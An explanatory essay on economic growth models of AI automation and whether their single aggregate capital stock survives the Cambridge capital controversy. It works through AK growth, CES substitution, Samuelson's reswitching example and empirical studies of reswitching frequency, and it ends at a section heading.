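# Do aggregate production function models of AI automation survive the critiques of capital aggregation?

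## How AI growth models use a single stock of capital

An aggregate production function is a formula that gives an economy's total output from a few totals, usually capital and labour. Economists write it Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Growth economists have relied on it since Robert Solow's papers of the 1950s, and most economic models of artificial intelligence start from it. To study what happens when machines can do people's work, economists typically change how readily K can substitute for L and work out the effects on growth, wages and profits.

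AI growth models combine lathes, lorries, warehouses, data centres and accounting software into a single capital aggregate, K, and treat it as a quantity of one uniform material. Economists have argued since the 1950s over whether such an aggregate has a consistent meaning. The argument matters again because forecasts of AI-driven growth, some of them above 30% a year, involve values of K far outside the observed range. How serious the old objections are depends on whether the forecasts require K, or whether the same conclusions follow for an economy with many different machines.

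### The parts of the formula

The marginal product of capital is the extra output from one more unit of capital when labour stays the same. It normally shrinks as capital grows, because each worker already has plenty of equipment. Economists call this diminishing returns. Suppose that 100 units of capital and a fixed workforce produce 100 units of output, and that output is proportional to capital raised to the power 0.35. A second hundred units of capital then adds about 27 units of output, and a third hundred adds about 19.

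In a competitive market, firms pay each factor its marginal product, because a firm keeps hiring as long as another unit brings in more than it costs. The fraction of all income that goes to capital or to labour, called its factor share, is that payment multiplied by the number of units and divided by total output. If doubling both inputs doubles output (constant returns to scale), the two shares add up to one. In the most common production function, the Cobb-Douglas function Y = K^α L^(1−α), capital's share equals the exponent α at every mix of inputs. Modellers therefore often set α to 0.35 because capital receives about 35% of income.

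Capital grows when people invest more than wears out. With a saving rate s and a depreciation rate δ (the fraction of the stock that wears out each year), the accumulation equation is

change in K = sY − δK.

Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, s(Y/K) − δ. Diminishing returns make output per unit of capital, Y/K, fall as the stock grows, so the growth rate also falls, reaching zero when investment only replaces the capital that wears out. Saving alone therefore cannot sustain growth. Workers must keep becoming more productive, and in rich countries technology has made them about 2% more productive each year, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a survey of AI growth models. Output and capital then grow at the same rate, and labour's share of income stays roughly constant. Both patterns have held well enough since the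 economist Nicholas Kaldor described them in 1957 that growth theorists call them the Kaldor facts. Models of advanced AI largely describe how these patterns could stop holding.

### How easily machines replace workers

The elasticity of substitution (σ) is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs used when their relative price changes by 1%. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of renting machines, and firms respond by using 0.5% more machines per worker, σ is 0.5. Labour's share of costs rises because firms have found few ways to replace workers. If firms instead use 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2 and labour's share falls. Economists call the inputs gross complements when σ is below 1 and gross substitutes when it is above 1.

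A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") keeps σ the same at every mix of inputs. In its simplest form it is

Y = [a·K^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where a is a weight between 0 and 1. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. What interests AI modellers is how the function behaves when K becomes enormous and L stays put.

When σ is above 1, ρ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the formula by K gives Y/K = [a + (1 − a)(L/K)^ρ]^(1/ρ). As capital grows, the labour term shrinks towards zero, leaving only a inside the brackets, so output per unit of capital falls towards a^(1/ρ) but never below it. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the capital term K^ρ shrinks towards zero as K grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of (1 − a)^(1/ρ)·L, which is set by the fixed quantity of labour. With Cobb-Douglas, output grows without limit as capital grows, but output per unit of capital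 falls towards zero.

The contrast is very large in numbers. With a = 0.5 and one unit of labour, output is as follows.

| Capital | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

At σ = 0.5, ten thousand times as much capital does not quite double output. At σ = 2, output per unit of capital is still 0.255 after the same increase, just above its floor of 0.25. Lasting growth also requires saving out of that output to more than cover depreciation. With a saving rate of s = 0.25 and a depreciation rate of δ = 0.05, a floor of 0.25 allows growth of 1.25% a year forever. With a saving rate of 0.15, accumulation stops.

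The same example shows why forecasts of wages and of the labour share can move in opposite directions. At σ = 2, labour's share falls from a half to 1% as capital rises from 1 to 10,000. The wage, which is labour's marginal product, rises about fiftyfold because the extra capital makes even easily replaced workers more productive.

Trammell and Korinek, relying on a review of the estimates by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues, put today's σ between capital and labour at no more than 1. A forecast that uses the last column therefore assumes that AI will raise σ above the range from which all the data come.

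### Growth when machines do all the work

As σ rises without limit, capital and labour become perfect substitutes. Machines can then replace workers at a fixed rate, and the CES function becomes Y = AK + BL, where A is output per unit of capital and B is output per worker. Trammell and Korinek describe A as "how many machines a machine can build per year". This description fits because machines and output are the same good in this model, so each unit of output that nobody consumes becomes a new machine.

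The human contribution BL stays fixed while AK grows, so after a time output is very nearly AK. Put Y = AK into the accumulation equation and the change in capital is sAK − δK. Divide by K and the growth rate is

g = sA − δ.

The growth rate no longer depends on the size of the capital stock, K, because no scarce human input remains to cause diminishing returns to machines. Capital accumulation alone therefore sustains growth. Economists call this AK growth.

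When machines do all the work, the growth rate depends only on the share of output saved, the output from each unit of capital, and the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose people save a quarter of output, each unit of capital yields 0.33 units of output a year, and 5% of the stock wears out each year. Growth is 0.25 × 0.33 − 0.05, or about 3% a year, close to the recent average for the world economy. If people instead save half of output and each unit of capital yields 0.7, growth is 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.05, or 30% a year, and the economy doubles in less than three years. Nobody could tell from growth statistics alone that the first economy was fully automated.

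Real figures give a result even lower than the first case. The research group Epoch AI starts GATE, its simulation of AI and the world economy, with world output of $110 trillion a year and a capital stock of $450 trillion, or about 24 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital. With the saving rate of about 27% that the group cites and its depreciation rate of 6.5%, g = sA − δ gives 0.1%. The result is near zero because Epoch AI estimated the capital stock by dividing a year's saving by a depreciation rate, rather than by counting machines, and that formula is right for an economy whose capital has stopped growing.

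Fast AK growth therefore needs an A several times higher than today's ratio of output to capital. The usual argument that full automation would raise A this much is based on the price of a digital worker. If building a digital worker costs much less than its work is worth, a dollar of investment split between digital workers and ordinary equipment yields far more than a dollar of equipment yields now.

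Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) made an early calculation of this kind in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They defined explosive growth as a year in which world output exceeds 130% of its previous maximum, and let investment add to two stocks, ordinary capital and digital workers. They put the cost of a digital worker at $15,000 by dividing an estimate of the human brain's computation, equivalent to 3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations a year, by the 2 × 10^18 operations a year that a dollar of hardware then bought. In their model, growth exceeds 30% a year if a digital worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the saving rate, so at $15,000 a saving rate of 20% is enough. For g = sA − δ to give the same growth at that saving rate, a dollar of capital, including digital workers, would have to yield at least $1.50 of output a year, about six times the present ratio. The saving rate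 needed for 30% growth rises with the cost of a digital worker, reaching 100% at $150,000.

In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of the century at about even. They built on older work, including a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth rises from 4.3% a year to the pace of improvement in computing, around 40%. Later models have superseded Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation but keep its central step of letting investment produce workers.

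An early reply, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), objected that the AK model depends on an exact parameter value. If output is A·K^α, growth continues at a constant rate when α is exactly 1, eventually fades when α is slightly less, and accelerates without limit when α is slightly more. The mathematics is right, but the objection is less damaging than it sounds because growth can take a long time to fade. With α at 0.95 in the 30% case above, capital is still growing at about 20% a year after it has multiplied a thousandfold.

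The Foundation for American Innovation's second point is closer to the aggregation problem. Increasing returns in one sector need not add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its revenue in better pizza-making may get more productive the more it sells, until people tire of pizza and want hamburgers, to which the pizza ideas do not apply. This objection concerns returns to scale and does not dispute the use of K itself, but it challenges the same step from parts to total that the older critics did.

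### What the family of models has in common

Trammell and Korinek fit most of the literature into one framework, sorted by whether machines take over the production of goods, research, or both. Their review has since appeared in the *Annual Review of Economics* (2026) and is a fair guide to what economists in this field agree on. Every model in it includes a total capital stock, K. The models differ in what else the production function contains and in which tasks K can perform.

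If A is fixed, full automation of production gives the constant AK growth rate, g = sA − δ. If technology also keeps improving the machines, A rises and g rises with it, so growth accelerates for as long as A rises. In theory papers, "explosive growth" often means this acceleration rather than growth above the 30% threshold. Trammell and Korinek reach the following long-run results in this setting.

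| Capital and labour in production | Growth | Labour share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close but imperfect substitutes | Growth rate keeps rising | Falls to zero | Rise ever faster |
| Perfect substitutes | Growth rate keeps rising | Falls to zero | Stagnate |
| Close but imperfect substitutes, with a fixed natural resource | Faster, but steady | Falls to zero | May rise or fall |
| Perfect substitutes, with a fixed natural resource | Faster, but steady | Falls to zero | Fall towards zero |

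The last two rows add a third total for land and natural resources, in a Cobb-Douglas form that keeps the resource share of income constant. Because these resources are scarce, accumulating capital can no longer sustain growth by itself. The steady growth rate becomes the rate of technical progress divided by the resource share. With technical progress of 1% a year and a resource share of 5%, that is 20% a year. In today's economy, where capital gets about a third of income, the same 1% gives 1.5%. Trammell and Korinek regard the resource limit as close to a technicality for the foreseeable future, since the resource share is below 5% and not visibly rising. They accept that a resource machines could not replace at all would limit growth more.

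Wages can also fall without any resource limit. Suppose some capital consists of tools for people and some consists of robots that work alone. When robots improve, investors move capital from tools to robots, so each worker has less equipment. Wages then rise only if technology in the sector that employs people improves fast enough to make up for the loss.

In one variant, machines need to replace people only in making other machines. Capital then grows at the AK rate whatever happens in the rest of the economy. If consumer goods still need labour, and σ in that sector is exactly 1, consumption grows at a fraction α of the rate of capital, and labour keeps a constant share of the income from consumer goods. In the 30% case with α at 0.35, consumption would grow by about 10.5% a year. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it needs σ to be exactly 1. It is still of some interest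 because AK growth originates in one sector, where machines make machines, and growth in the rest of the economy follows from it.

Many of the newer models divide production into tasks that are all required and are gross complements. Machines can do a fraction b of the tasks, and people must do the rest. If capital is plentiful, firms spread it evenly over the tasks machines can do, K/b to each, and spread people over the others. Automating more tasks then raises output mainly by concentrating labour on fewer tasks. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, the number of people per remaining task doubles. With σ = 0.5 and unlimited capital, output reaches 4 times its level without automation when machines do half the tasks, and 100 times when they do nine tenths. It stays finite until machines do everything. Spreading K evenly assumes that the stock used to keep the accounts this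 year can drive lorries next year, in whatever proportions the formula requires.

That ceiling is the bottleneck conclusion. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives its current form and calls the hard-to-automate tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti fitted a task model to important sectors of the US economy and found that capital's productivity at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour's. On this account, automation raises growth by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. In a summary of their work, Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation, and adds that automation can also create bottlenecks and spread capital thin. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the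 vast majority of weak links, so the large gains would come late.

In the standard model of research, the growth rate of technology depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, and falls as the stock of ideas grows, at a strength β, because the easy ideas are found first. If machines do the research, K replaces the number of researchers. Better technology then raises output, some of the output becomes more capital, and more capital means more research. If goods still need human labour, this loop makes growth hyperbolic (so fast that the model reaches infinite output at a finite date) only when λ is larger than β. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate for the US economy that puts λ/β at about one third, well below the required 1, though they find ratios above 1 for computer chips and AI software taken separately. If machines can also replace people in making goods, their model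 gives hyperbolic growth at any λ and β. The same K is used for research and for making goods, so the model does not distinguish a dollar's worth of looms from a dollar's worth of laboratories.

### Putting numbers in

A calibrated model has specific values for every quantity, so that it yields dates and growth rates. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is the most explicit example that joins economics to the engineering of AI. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), gives world output as

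Y = A · T^(1−α−μ) · K^α · F^μ.

Here A is the general level of technology, K is ordinary physical capital in dollars, and F is land and other resources in fixed supply. The default settings leave F out. T is effective labour, a CES total over all tasks that adds human workers to "digital workers", with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of about 0.6.

T depends on another total, effective compute, which is the computing capacity of the world's chips multiplied by an index of AI software efficiency. The compute used for training determines what fraction of tasks AI can do. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase adds the same number of percentage points, until AI can do every task at 10^36.5 effective operations. The compute used to run the trained systems determines the number of digital workers. A planner who maximises the welfare of a representative household divides each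 year's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. *GATE* therefore has two capital aggregates, one measured in dollars and one in operations, and the planner can convert output into either. Once compute can supply all the labour, both main inputs grow with investment, and the economy converges on what the paper calls "AK-style dynamics".

In the runs that Epoch AI published in March 2025, investment in compute can exceed 10% of world output, about fifty times the level at that time. The world gathers enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades. During the period of automation, growth is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or between 6% and 60% a year. Epoch AI advises against reading these results as precise predictions because, with default settings, the model's planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, far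 more than was actually invested.

The width of the range depends largely on the price of a digital worker. For the hardest tasks, Epoch AI's default is 10^24 effective operations a year per human equivalent, and a dollar of chips supplies 10^18. A digital worker therefore costs $1 million at the efficiency of early 2025, compared with $15,000 in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate. Both figures start from the same estimate of the brain's computation. Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI adjusts that estimate upward by one to two orders of magnitude, reasoning that the brain is unusually efficient. In the simulation, AI can do the hardest work cheaply only after chips and software improve.

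*GATE* cannot produce some of the conclusions. It holds general technology constant, partly because automated research would introduce hyperbolic growth, which makes the planner's problem hard to solve. All its acceleration comes from accumulating capital and compute, and from better chips and AI software. Because a planner makes the decisions, the model has no wages or interest rate. Epoch AI also warns that the simulation probably predicts poorly near and beyond full automation, where the AK formula would apply.

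A newer model, in the Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), returns to a single capital total. It uses labour and "a single capital good", with no distinction between compute and other capital, and K is the sum of the capital used in each task. The paper traces three scenarios to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, growth reaches 15% a year, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% below the path they would have followed without AI, and wages elsewhere 34% above it. Automated research contributes under 1% of labour productivity in every scenario, though Korinek and colleagues regard that as a lower bound because their model omits some of the feedback between research and automation.

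### Five conclusions and three critiques

Despite their differences, the models support five conclusions. We can test each by asking whether it still follows if there is no single capital stock, K, to put in the production function.

1. Once machines do all the work, including the work of making machines, growth sustains itself through accumulation alone.
2. Once machines also do the research, growth keeps accelerating and may become hyperbolic, a possibility that Tom Davidson and co-authors have worked out for AI hardware and software in particular.
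3. As long as some essential tasks still need people, those tasks hold output down, however cheap everything else becomes.
4. Labour's share of income falls as machines replace people, and wages may fall with it.
5. With values estimated from data, the models can say roughly when automation will arrive and how fast the economy will then grow.

The critiques all predate the models. Joan Robinson, Piero Sraffa and others at Cambridge in England argued that the value of a mixed collection of machines depends on the interest rate, so K cannot explain the return on capital. They also argued that firms may drop a production method as the interest rate rises, then return to it at a still higher rate (reswitching). Franklin Fisher proved that different firms' machines can be added into a single stock that correctly predicts output only under conditions so narrow that no actual economy is likely to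 meet them. Anwar Shaikh, followed by Jesus Felipe and John McCombie, showed that an aggregate production function can fit the data well even where no such function exists, because an accounting identity links output, wages and profits whatever the technology.

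## When the value of capital depends on the interest rate

Joan Robinson opened the Cambridge controversy in 1953 with a question about units. Labour is measured in hours and land in acres, but the K in a production function covers ovens, cranes and office blocks, which share no physical unit. She complained that teachers hurry students along and hope they "forget to ask in what units C", her symbol for capital, "is measured". Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow's "Three Denials"*, recall that she called the uniform machines the formula would need "leets", which is "steel" spelt backwards.

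In practice, statisticians add machines together by value. Robinson saw two ways to value a machine, and both require an interest rate. One is to estimate what the machine will earn and discount the later earnings. The other is to add up what the machine cost to make, adding more interest to money spent earlier. The total value of capital therefore depends on the interest rate, but in the textbook theory that total is supposed to explain the interest rate, which is the marginal product of capital. In 1962, Sraffa asked what good such a quantity could be.

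A circle of this kind need not be fatal, because economists routinely solve for several unknowns at once. *On the survival of a flawed theory of capital* (Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura, 2024) explains why it was serious for the theory that J. B. Clark and others built around 1900. That theory took the quantity of capital as given, like the number of workers. Competition could change capital's form, from looms to lorries, but not its amount. A sum of values cannot be given in that sense, because it changes with the interest rate.

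### Samuelson's example

Paul Samuelson of MIT, in the American Cambridge, began as the chief defender of the textbook theory. In the article that ended the first phase of the dispute, Samuelson (1966), in *A Summing Up*, he showed with a small example how the theory can go wrong. Firms can make the same good by two techniques, both using only labour. The two-stage technique takes 2 units of labour two periods before the output is ready and 6 units at the time of output. The one-stage technique takes 7 units one period before. (Samuelson placed all the labour one period earlier, which raises both costs in the same proportion and leaves the choice between them unchanged.)

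Labour paid for early ties up money. Let R be one plus the interest rate, so that R = 1.5 means 50% a period, and let a unit of labour cost 1. The costs of a unit of output are then

- two-stage: 2R² + 6
- one-stage: 7R.

The two costs are equal when 2R² − 7R + 6 = 0. This factors into (2R − 3)(R − 2) = 0, so they are equal at R = 1.5 and R = 2. With no interest, the one-stage technique costs 7 and the two-stage technique costs 8. At 75% interest, the two-stage technique is slightly cheaper, at 12.125 against 12.25. At 150%, the one-stage technique is cheaper again, at 17.5 against 18.5. Firms drop the one-stage technique when interest passes 50% and return to it when interest passes 100%, a pattern called reswitching.

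At low interest rates, the technique that uses 7 units of labour is cheaper than the two-stage technique, which uses 8, because cost depends mainly on total labour. At middling rates, the two-stage technique is cheaper because most of its labour comes at the end. At very high rates, compound interest on its 2 early units outweighs that advantage. The example doesn't require absurdly high annual rates, because a period can be any length. If a period is ten years, 50% and 100% correspond to about 4.1% and 7.2% a year.

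To find the value of capital, suppose that 56 workers produce 8 units every period with the one-stage technique, or 7 with the two-stage technique. The only capital is unfinished goods, worth the wages already spent on them plus interest. With the one-stage technique, this capital is worth one period's wages for all 56 workers. With the two-stage technique, 14 workers start goods each period and 42 finish them, so the stock consists of a new batch worth 14 wages and an older one worth 14R wages. Competition sets the wage so that the price of the good just covers its cost. The results, in units of output, are as follows.

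| Interest rate | Technique in use | Output | Total wages | Value of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | One-stage | 8 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| Just under 50% | One-stage | 8 | 5.33 | 5.33 |
| Just over 50% | Two-stage | 7 | 5.33 | 3.33 |
| Just under 100% | Two-stage | 7 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Just over 100% | One-stage | 8 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

As the interest rate rises from 0% to 50%, nothing physical changes, but the value of capital falls by a third. Economists call this a price Wicksell effect. At 50% the technique changes and capital falls from 5.33 to 3.33, as textbooks predict when the interest rate rises. At 100% the technique changes back and capital rises from 3 to 4, which is called reverse capital deepening.

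If the interest rate falls from just over 100% to just under it, capital per worker falls from 4 to 3, output per worker falls from 8 to 7, and the ratio of capital to output falls from 0.50 to 0.43. In the textbook model, all three would rise. A higher interest rate still always goes with a lower wage, as in the textbook model.

The marginal product of capital causes a subtler problem. At the 100% switch, the one-stage technique uses one more unit of capital and yields one more unit of output, a return of 100%. At the 50% switch, it uses two more units of capital for one more unit of output, a return of 50%. Both returns equal the interest rate, as the theory requires. But the two techniques are the same at both switches, so we can't tell from their technical properties whether the marginal product is 50% or 100% without already knowing the interest rate.

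Measuring capital in different units does not help either. As the interest rate rises from 50% to 100%, the value of the two-stage technique's unfinished goods falls from 3.33 to 3 when measured in output, but rises from 35 to 42 units of labour when measured in wages. The jump at 100% is upward in both measures.

### The surrogate production function

Samuelson had taken the opposite side in 1962, defending three claims of the older theory as parables, or simple stories that predict how a complicated economy behaves. The claims were that the diminishing marginal product of capital determines the interest rate, that more capital always goes with a lower interest rate, and that the scarcity of capital and labour, through their marginal products, determines how income divides between their owners.

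Samuelson imagined a "book of blueprints" listing every technique, each with its own kind of machine. He argued that an economy choosing from the book would behave as if it had a single uniform capital "jelly" and a smooth production function, which he called the surrogate production function.

Its construction uses the wage–profit curve, which gives the highest wage that firms using a technique can pay at each interest rate. If each worker produces y and uses capital worth k, the wage is w = y − rk, where r is the interest rate. If k does not vary with r, the curve is a straight line with slope −k. At each interest rate, firms choose the technique with the highest line. With very many techniques, the outer edge of all the lines becomes a smooth curve whose steepness gives capital per worker. This curve flattens as the interest rate rises, so capital per worker falls, and its marginal product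 equals the interest rate. Two straight lines cross at most once, so reswitching cannot happen.

Samuelson's construction depends on the lines being straight, and in 1970 the Italian economist Pierangelo Garegnani worked out what that requires. For k to stay fixed while the interest rate moves, the price of machines in terms of consumer goods must stay fixed too, so both industries must use capital and labour in the same proportions. Goods made under identical conditions are in effect one good. As Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura put it, Samuelson had shown only that equal assumptions give equal results. Kersting and Schefold (2021), in *Best techniques leave little room for substitution*, point out a small gap in Garegnani's proof that straight lines are necessary, but they accept that, coincidences aside, the construction needs them. They also recall that Samuelson had to assume each technique's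 machines were useless to every other technique. If firms could combine methods from two straight-line techniques, the mixture would generally have a curved line and beat both originals where they cross.

The error can be large when the curves bend. In the example, at 50% interest, the slope of the one-stage curve implies a capital stock of 3.56 for the 56 workers, but the true value is 5.33. Putting 3.56 into the surrogate function gives an output of 7.11, but the workers produce 8. Kersting and Schefold call this kind of gap declination, after the angle between a compass needle and true north, and it can occur without reswitching.

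Samuelson's student David Levhari tried to defend the parables in 1965 with a proof that reswitching could not occur in an economy where every good is used, directly or indirectly, to make every other good. Luigi Pasinetti presented a counterexample at a congress the same year. More counterexamples followed in a symposium in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, where Samuelson conceded that the traditional account, in which lower interest rates bring more mechanised and more productive methods, "cannot be universally valid".

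### What the critics thought they had shown

The critics agreed about the logic but drew different lessons from it. Robinson came to regard reswitching as a distraction. She objected to treating a list of possible equilibria as a path that an economy could follow. In the table above, an economy cannot move from one row to the next just because the interest rate rises, since its unfinished goods do not suit the other technique. Sraffa was concerned with the theory of value. In his system, technology and the wage together determine the interest rate and all prices, so technology alone does not determine how income is divided between wages and profits. Garegnani extended the criticism to every older theory in which supply and demand for capital determine a long-run rate of return.

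Pasinetti insisted that reswitching can occur in any model, however detailed, so aggregation is not the source of the problem. He also held that a sum of values does not belong in the same formula as hours of labour and acres of land. Franklin Fisher disagreed, arguing that reswitching seems paradoxical only if one expects aggregate capital to behave like a single input, and that each individual machine can still have a marginal product. Felipe and McCombie add that capital is less unusual in this respect than Robinson believed, because an hour of one person's labour is hardly the same input as an hour of another's.

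Samuelson's example partly supports each of them. As Pasinetti said, the return of the one-stage technique is a fact about costs that can be derived without defining K. But the paradox appears only when someone adds up the unfinished goods and expects the sum to fall as the interest rate rises. A model that lists its machines separately therefore avoids the contradiction in the parables, though it may still include techniques that go out of use and come back.

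### Why economists kept the aggregate

Robert Solow had never claimed much for K. In 1966 he called the aggregate production function "an illuminating parable, or else a mere device for handling data", to be dropped once it stopped giving good results or something better came along. Ten years later he said he had meant his own conditions for adding up capital to show "the hopelessness of any formal justification". He defended using such a function on practical grounds, if it fits the data on inputs and output without help from data on factor shares, and if its slopes then come close to actual wages and profits. C. E. Ferguson, another defender, granted in 1969 that the Cambridge criticism was valid, said that its importance was a question for econometricians, and admitted that until they answered it he was relying on faith.

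Nunes-Pereira and Graça Moura call this position instrumentalism, the view that a theory need only be useful, not true. They trace it to Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that economists should judge a theory by its predictions alone. They find the same attitude in later macroeconomists who keep K because it makes their models solvable, and they do not think it justifies the practice. Baqaee and Farhi (2018) are more forgiving in *The Microeconomic Foundations of Aggregate Production Functions*. They write that the English side won the argument but had no workable replacement when economists lacked detailed data and computing power. Solow's function needed only one or two numbers. Baqaee and Farhi think the lack of data and computing power is no longer an excuse, and their own theorem builds the aggregate from individual producers.

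Solow's defence of using K is reasonable for ordinary purposes if a good fit is real evidence, which the accounting identity puts in doubt. The defence is much weaker for forecasts of full automation, because it justifies using K only as long as K gives good empirical results, and nobody has results from an economy that grows by 30% a year.

### How often the anomalies occur

Ferguson's question went unanswered for decades. Several researchers looked for reswitching in input–output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, and found none. Most had compared whole countries or whole years, so they considered the 1990 way of making steel only alongside the 1990 way of growing wheat, for example, and left out nearly all the available combinations.

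Han and Schefold (2006), in *An empirical investigation of paradoxes*, corrected the mistake. They took 32 tables from nine rich countries, dated between 1968 and 1990, and compared them in all 496 possible pairs. Within a pair, each of 33 industries could use either table's method, which gives about 8.6 billion techniques. They then computed the cheapest technique as the interest rate rose one percentage point at a time, and found 4,389 switch points across all the pairs.

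| What happens as interest rises and the wage falls | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per worker falls, and the switching industry uses more labour | 4,229 | 96.35% |
| Capital per worker falls, but the switching industry uses less labour | 100 | 2.28% |
| Capital per worker rises, though the switching industry uses more labour | 32 | 0.73% |
| Capital per worker rises, and the switching industry uses less labour | 28 | 0.64% |

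Reverse capital deepening occurred at 60 switch points, or 1.4% of the total. It was somewhat more common in comparisons within one country, with 12 cases out of 535. Reswitching occurred once, in a comparison of Germany and Canada in 1990. The Canadian method for rubber and plastics was cheaper at interest rates up to 64%, the German method from 65% to 69%, and the Canadian method again at 70%.

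The reversals can also be tiny. In the example Han and Schefold print, from British tables for 1979 and 1984, a rise in the interest rate from 79% to 80% raises capital per worker by 0.2%. Interest rates this high appear because the tables cover only materials and services used up in production. They leave out durable machines and buildings, which the controversy was about. Han and Schefold call this the most important gap for later work to fill. The tables also record money values, while the theory needs physical quantities. In some older tables, outdated methods beat newer ones, which suggests faulty data.

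Zambelli (2018), in *The aggregate production function is NOT neoclassical*, reached a seemingly opposite result. He combined production methods from 30 countries and 31 industries and checked the outcome against five criteria, including whether the value of capital per worker falls as the profit rate rises, with physical net output held fixed, and whether prices move steadily in one direction. The textbook properties did not hold. According to the blogger Vienneau (2021), they failed in about 60% of cases, mostly because of price Wicksell effects.

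The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Han and Schefold counted only what happens when a technique changes, whereas Zambelli also counted changes in the value of capital between switches, when firms keep the same methods. A later recount of Zambelli's results by Jakob Kalb found reverse capital deepening at under 2% of switch points, close to the earlier figure. Reswitching is therefore rare. Revaluation of an unchanged capital stock is common, and Han and Schefold noted that capital per worker varied with the interest rate, at least to some extent, along every wage–profit curve.

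Economists now have a theoretical reason to expect reswitching to be rare. For a discarded method to return as the interest rate rises, the prices of its inputs must shift enough to offset the steady fall in wages. Schefold (2023), in *The rarity of reswitching explained*, proves that the probability that a given pair of methods reswitches tends to zero as the number of industries grows. The proofs assume that most relative prices move moderately or in one direction as the interest rate changes, and that the alternative methods are spread evenly over the possibilities. Fabio Petri, who has long argued that reswitching is more frequent, disputes the assumption of an even spread. The theorem also doesn't rule out reversals in a large economy, which has many switch points, so some reversals could occur even if each one is very unlikely.

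Schefold's change of mind carries some weight because in the 1970s he had expected to find reswitching often. He argues that if reversals were as common as normal switches, nobody could predict whether lower wages would raise employment. Because reversals are rare, applied economists can keep using the theory as a tool. Schefold does not think this vindicates the textbook theory, and it does not make K a technical quantity.

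### Why nearly straight curves matter

The practical case for K now depends on how straight the wage–profit curves are. If they are nearly straight, the value of capital per worker in each technique barely changes with the interest rate, and the surrogate function is a fair approximation. Schefold has argued that large economies tend towards this condition. When many industries buy from one another in irregular patterns, their price movements largely average out.

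Han and Schefold point out that even a slightly bent curve can cross a straight line twice. If the curves were perfectly straight, relative prices would never respond to the interest rate and would reflect only the labour that goes into each good. That is the labour theory of value, which the defenders of marginal productivity reject. They therefore need curves that bend, but little enough for K to remain a usable measure of capital. Zambelli objects to inferring the value of capital from the shape of a curve and says that researchers should calculate it directly.

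Kersting and Schefold then found a different problem with the surrogate function. Even in a very large set of techniques, few are the cheapest at any interest rate. With s techniques, the expected number that are cheapest at some rate is about (2/3) ln s. For the 8.6 billion techniques in each of Han and Schefold's comparisons, the formula gives about 15, and the actual average was about ten over the part of the interest-rate range they examined. At interest rates that matter in practice, only one or two remain, with almost the same capital per worker. Firms would then hardly change their mix of capital and labour when wages or interest rates moved.

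On this account, large changes of method come from technical progress. AI automation is technical progress, because it gives firms methods they did not have before, so the result does not count against the possibility that machines will replace people. It does count against treating a smooth production function as a list of methods already available to firms, from which they would choose ones that use ever more capital as its price fell.

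### What this means for AI growth models

In an AK model the return on capital is A − δ, output per unit of capital minus depreciation. This calculation is sound if machines and output are the same good. If K is a sum of prices, A depends on prices as well as technology. With the one-stage technique, output per unit of capital is 1 at zero interest, 1.5 at 50% and 2 at 100%, although the workers do the same thing at each rate. An AI model that takes A from today's accounts and uses it to calculate the future interest rate therefore assumes that today's prices will still apply. The objection affects Epoch AI's *GATE* less directly because it has no interest rate, but its starting capital stock is still a money value at today's prices.

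The same problem can also affect predictions about saving. In the standard account, when people save more, the interest rate falls and firms take on the extra capital. But when the rate falls past the 100% switch, the value of the capital that firms want drops from 4 to 3, so the extra saving goes unused. The evidence suggests such reversals are uncommon, and a modeller can reasonably ignore them for small changes in interest rates near today's levels.

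Forecasts of explosive growth, however, imply large changes in interest rates. In an AK economy that grows by 30% a year, capital must earn at least 30%, since growth comes entirely from reinvested output. If two projects need the same amount of labour, but one needs it ten years before completion and the other one year before, the first costs 1.4 times as much as the second at 4% interest and 10.6 times as much at 30%. A total that combines slow projects such as power stations with quick ones such as software would therefore change greatly in value even if nobody built or scrapped anything. Using fixed base-year prices avoids the jump, but the weights in the total then reflect an interest rate that no longer applies. Reswitching is rare, but this revaluation can happen without it.

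Statements about physical quantities do not have this problem. Suppose that in a year, 100 robots and 10 factories can replace whatever wears out and also build 30 more robots and 3 more factories, without human help. Given enough raw materials, both stocks can then grow by 30% a year, whatever the interest rate and whatever the price of a robot relative to a factory. Similarly, if every new house needs an hour of a human inspector's time, the number of new houses cannot exceed the number of hours inspectors work, however cheap bricks become.

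## When different machines can be added into one stock

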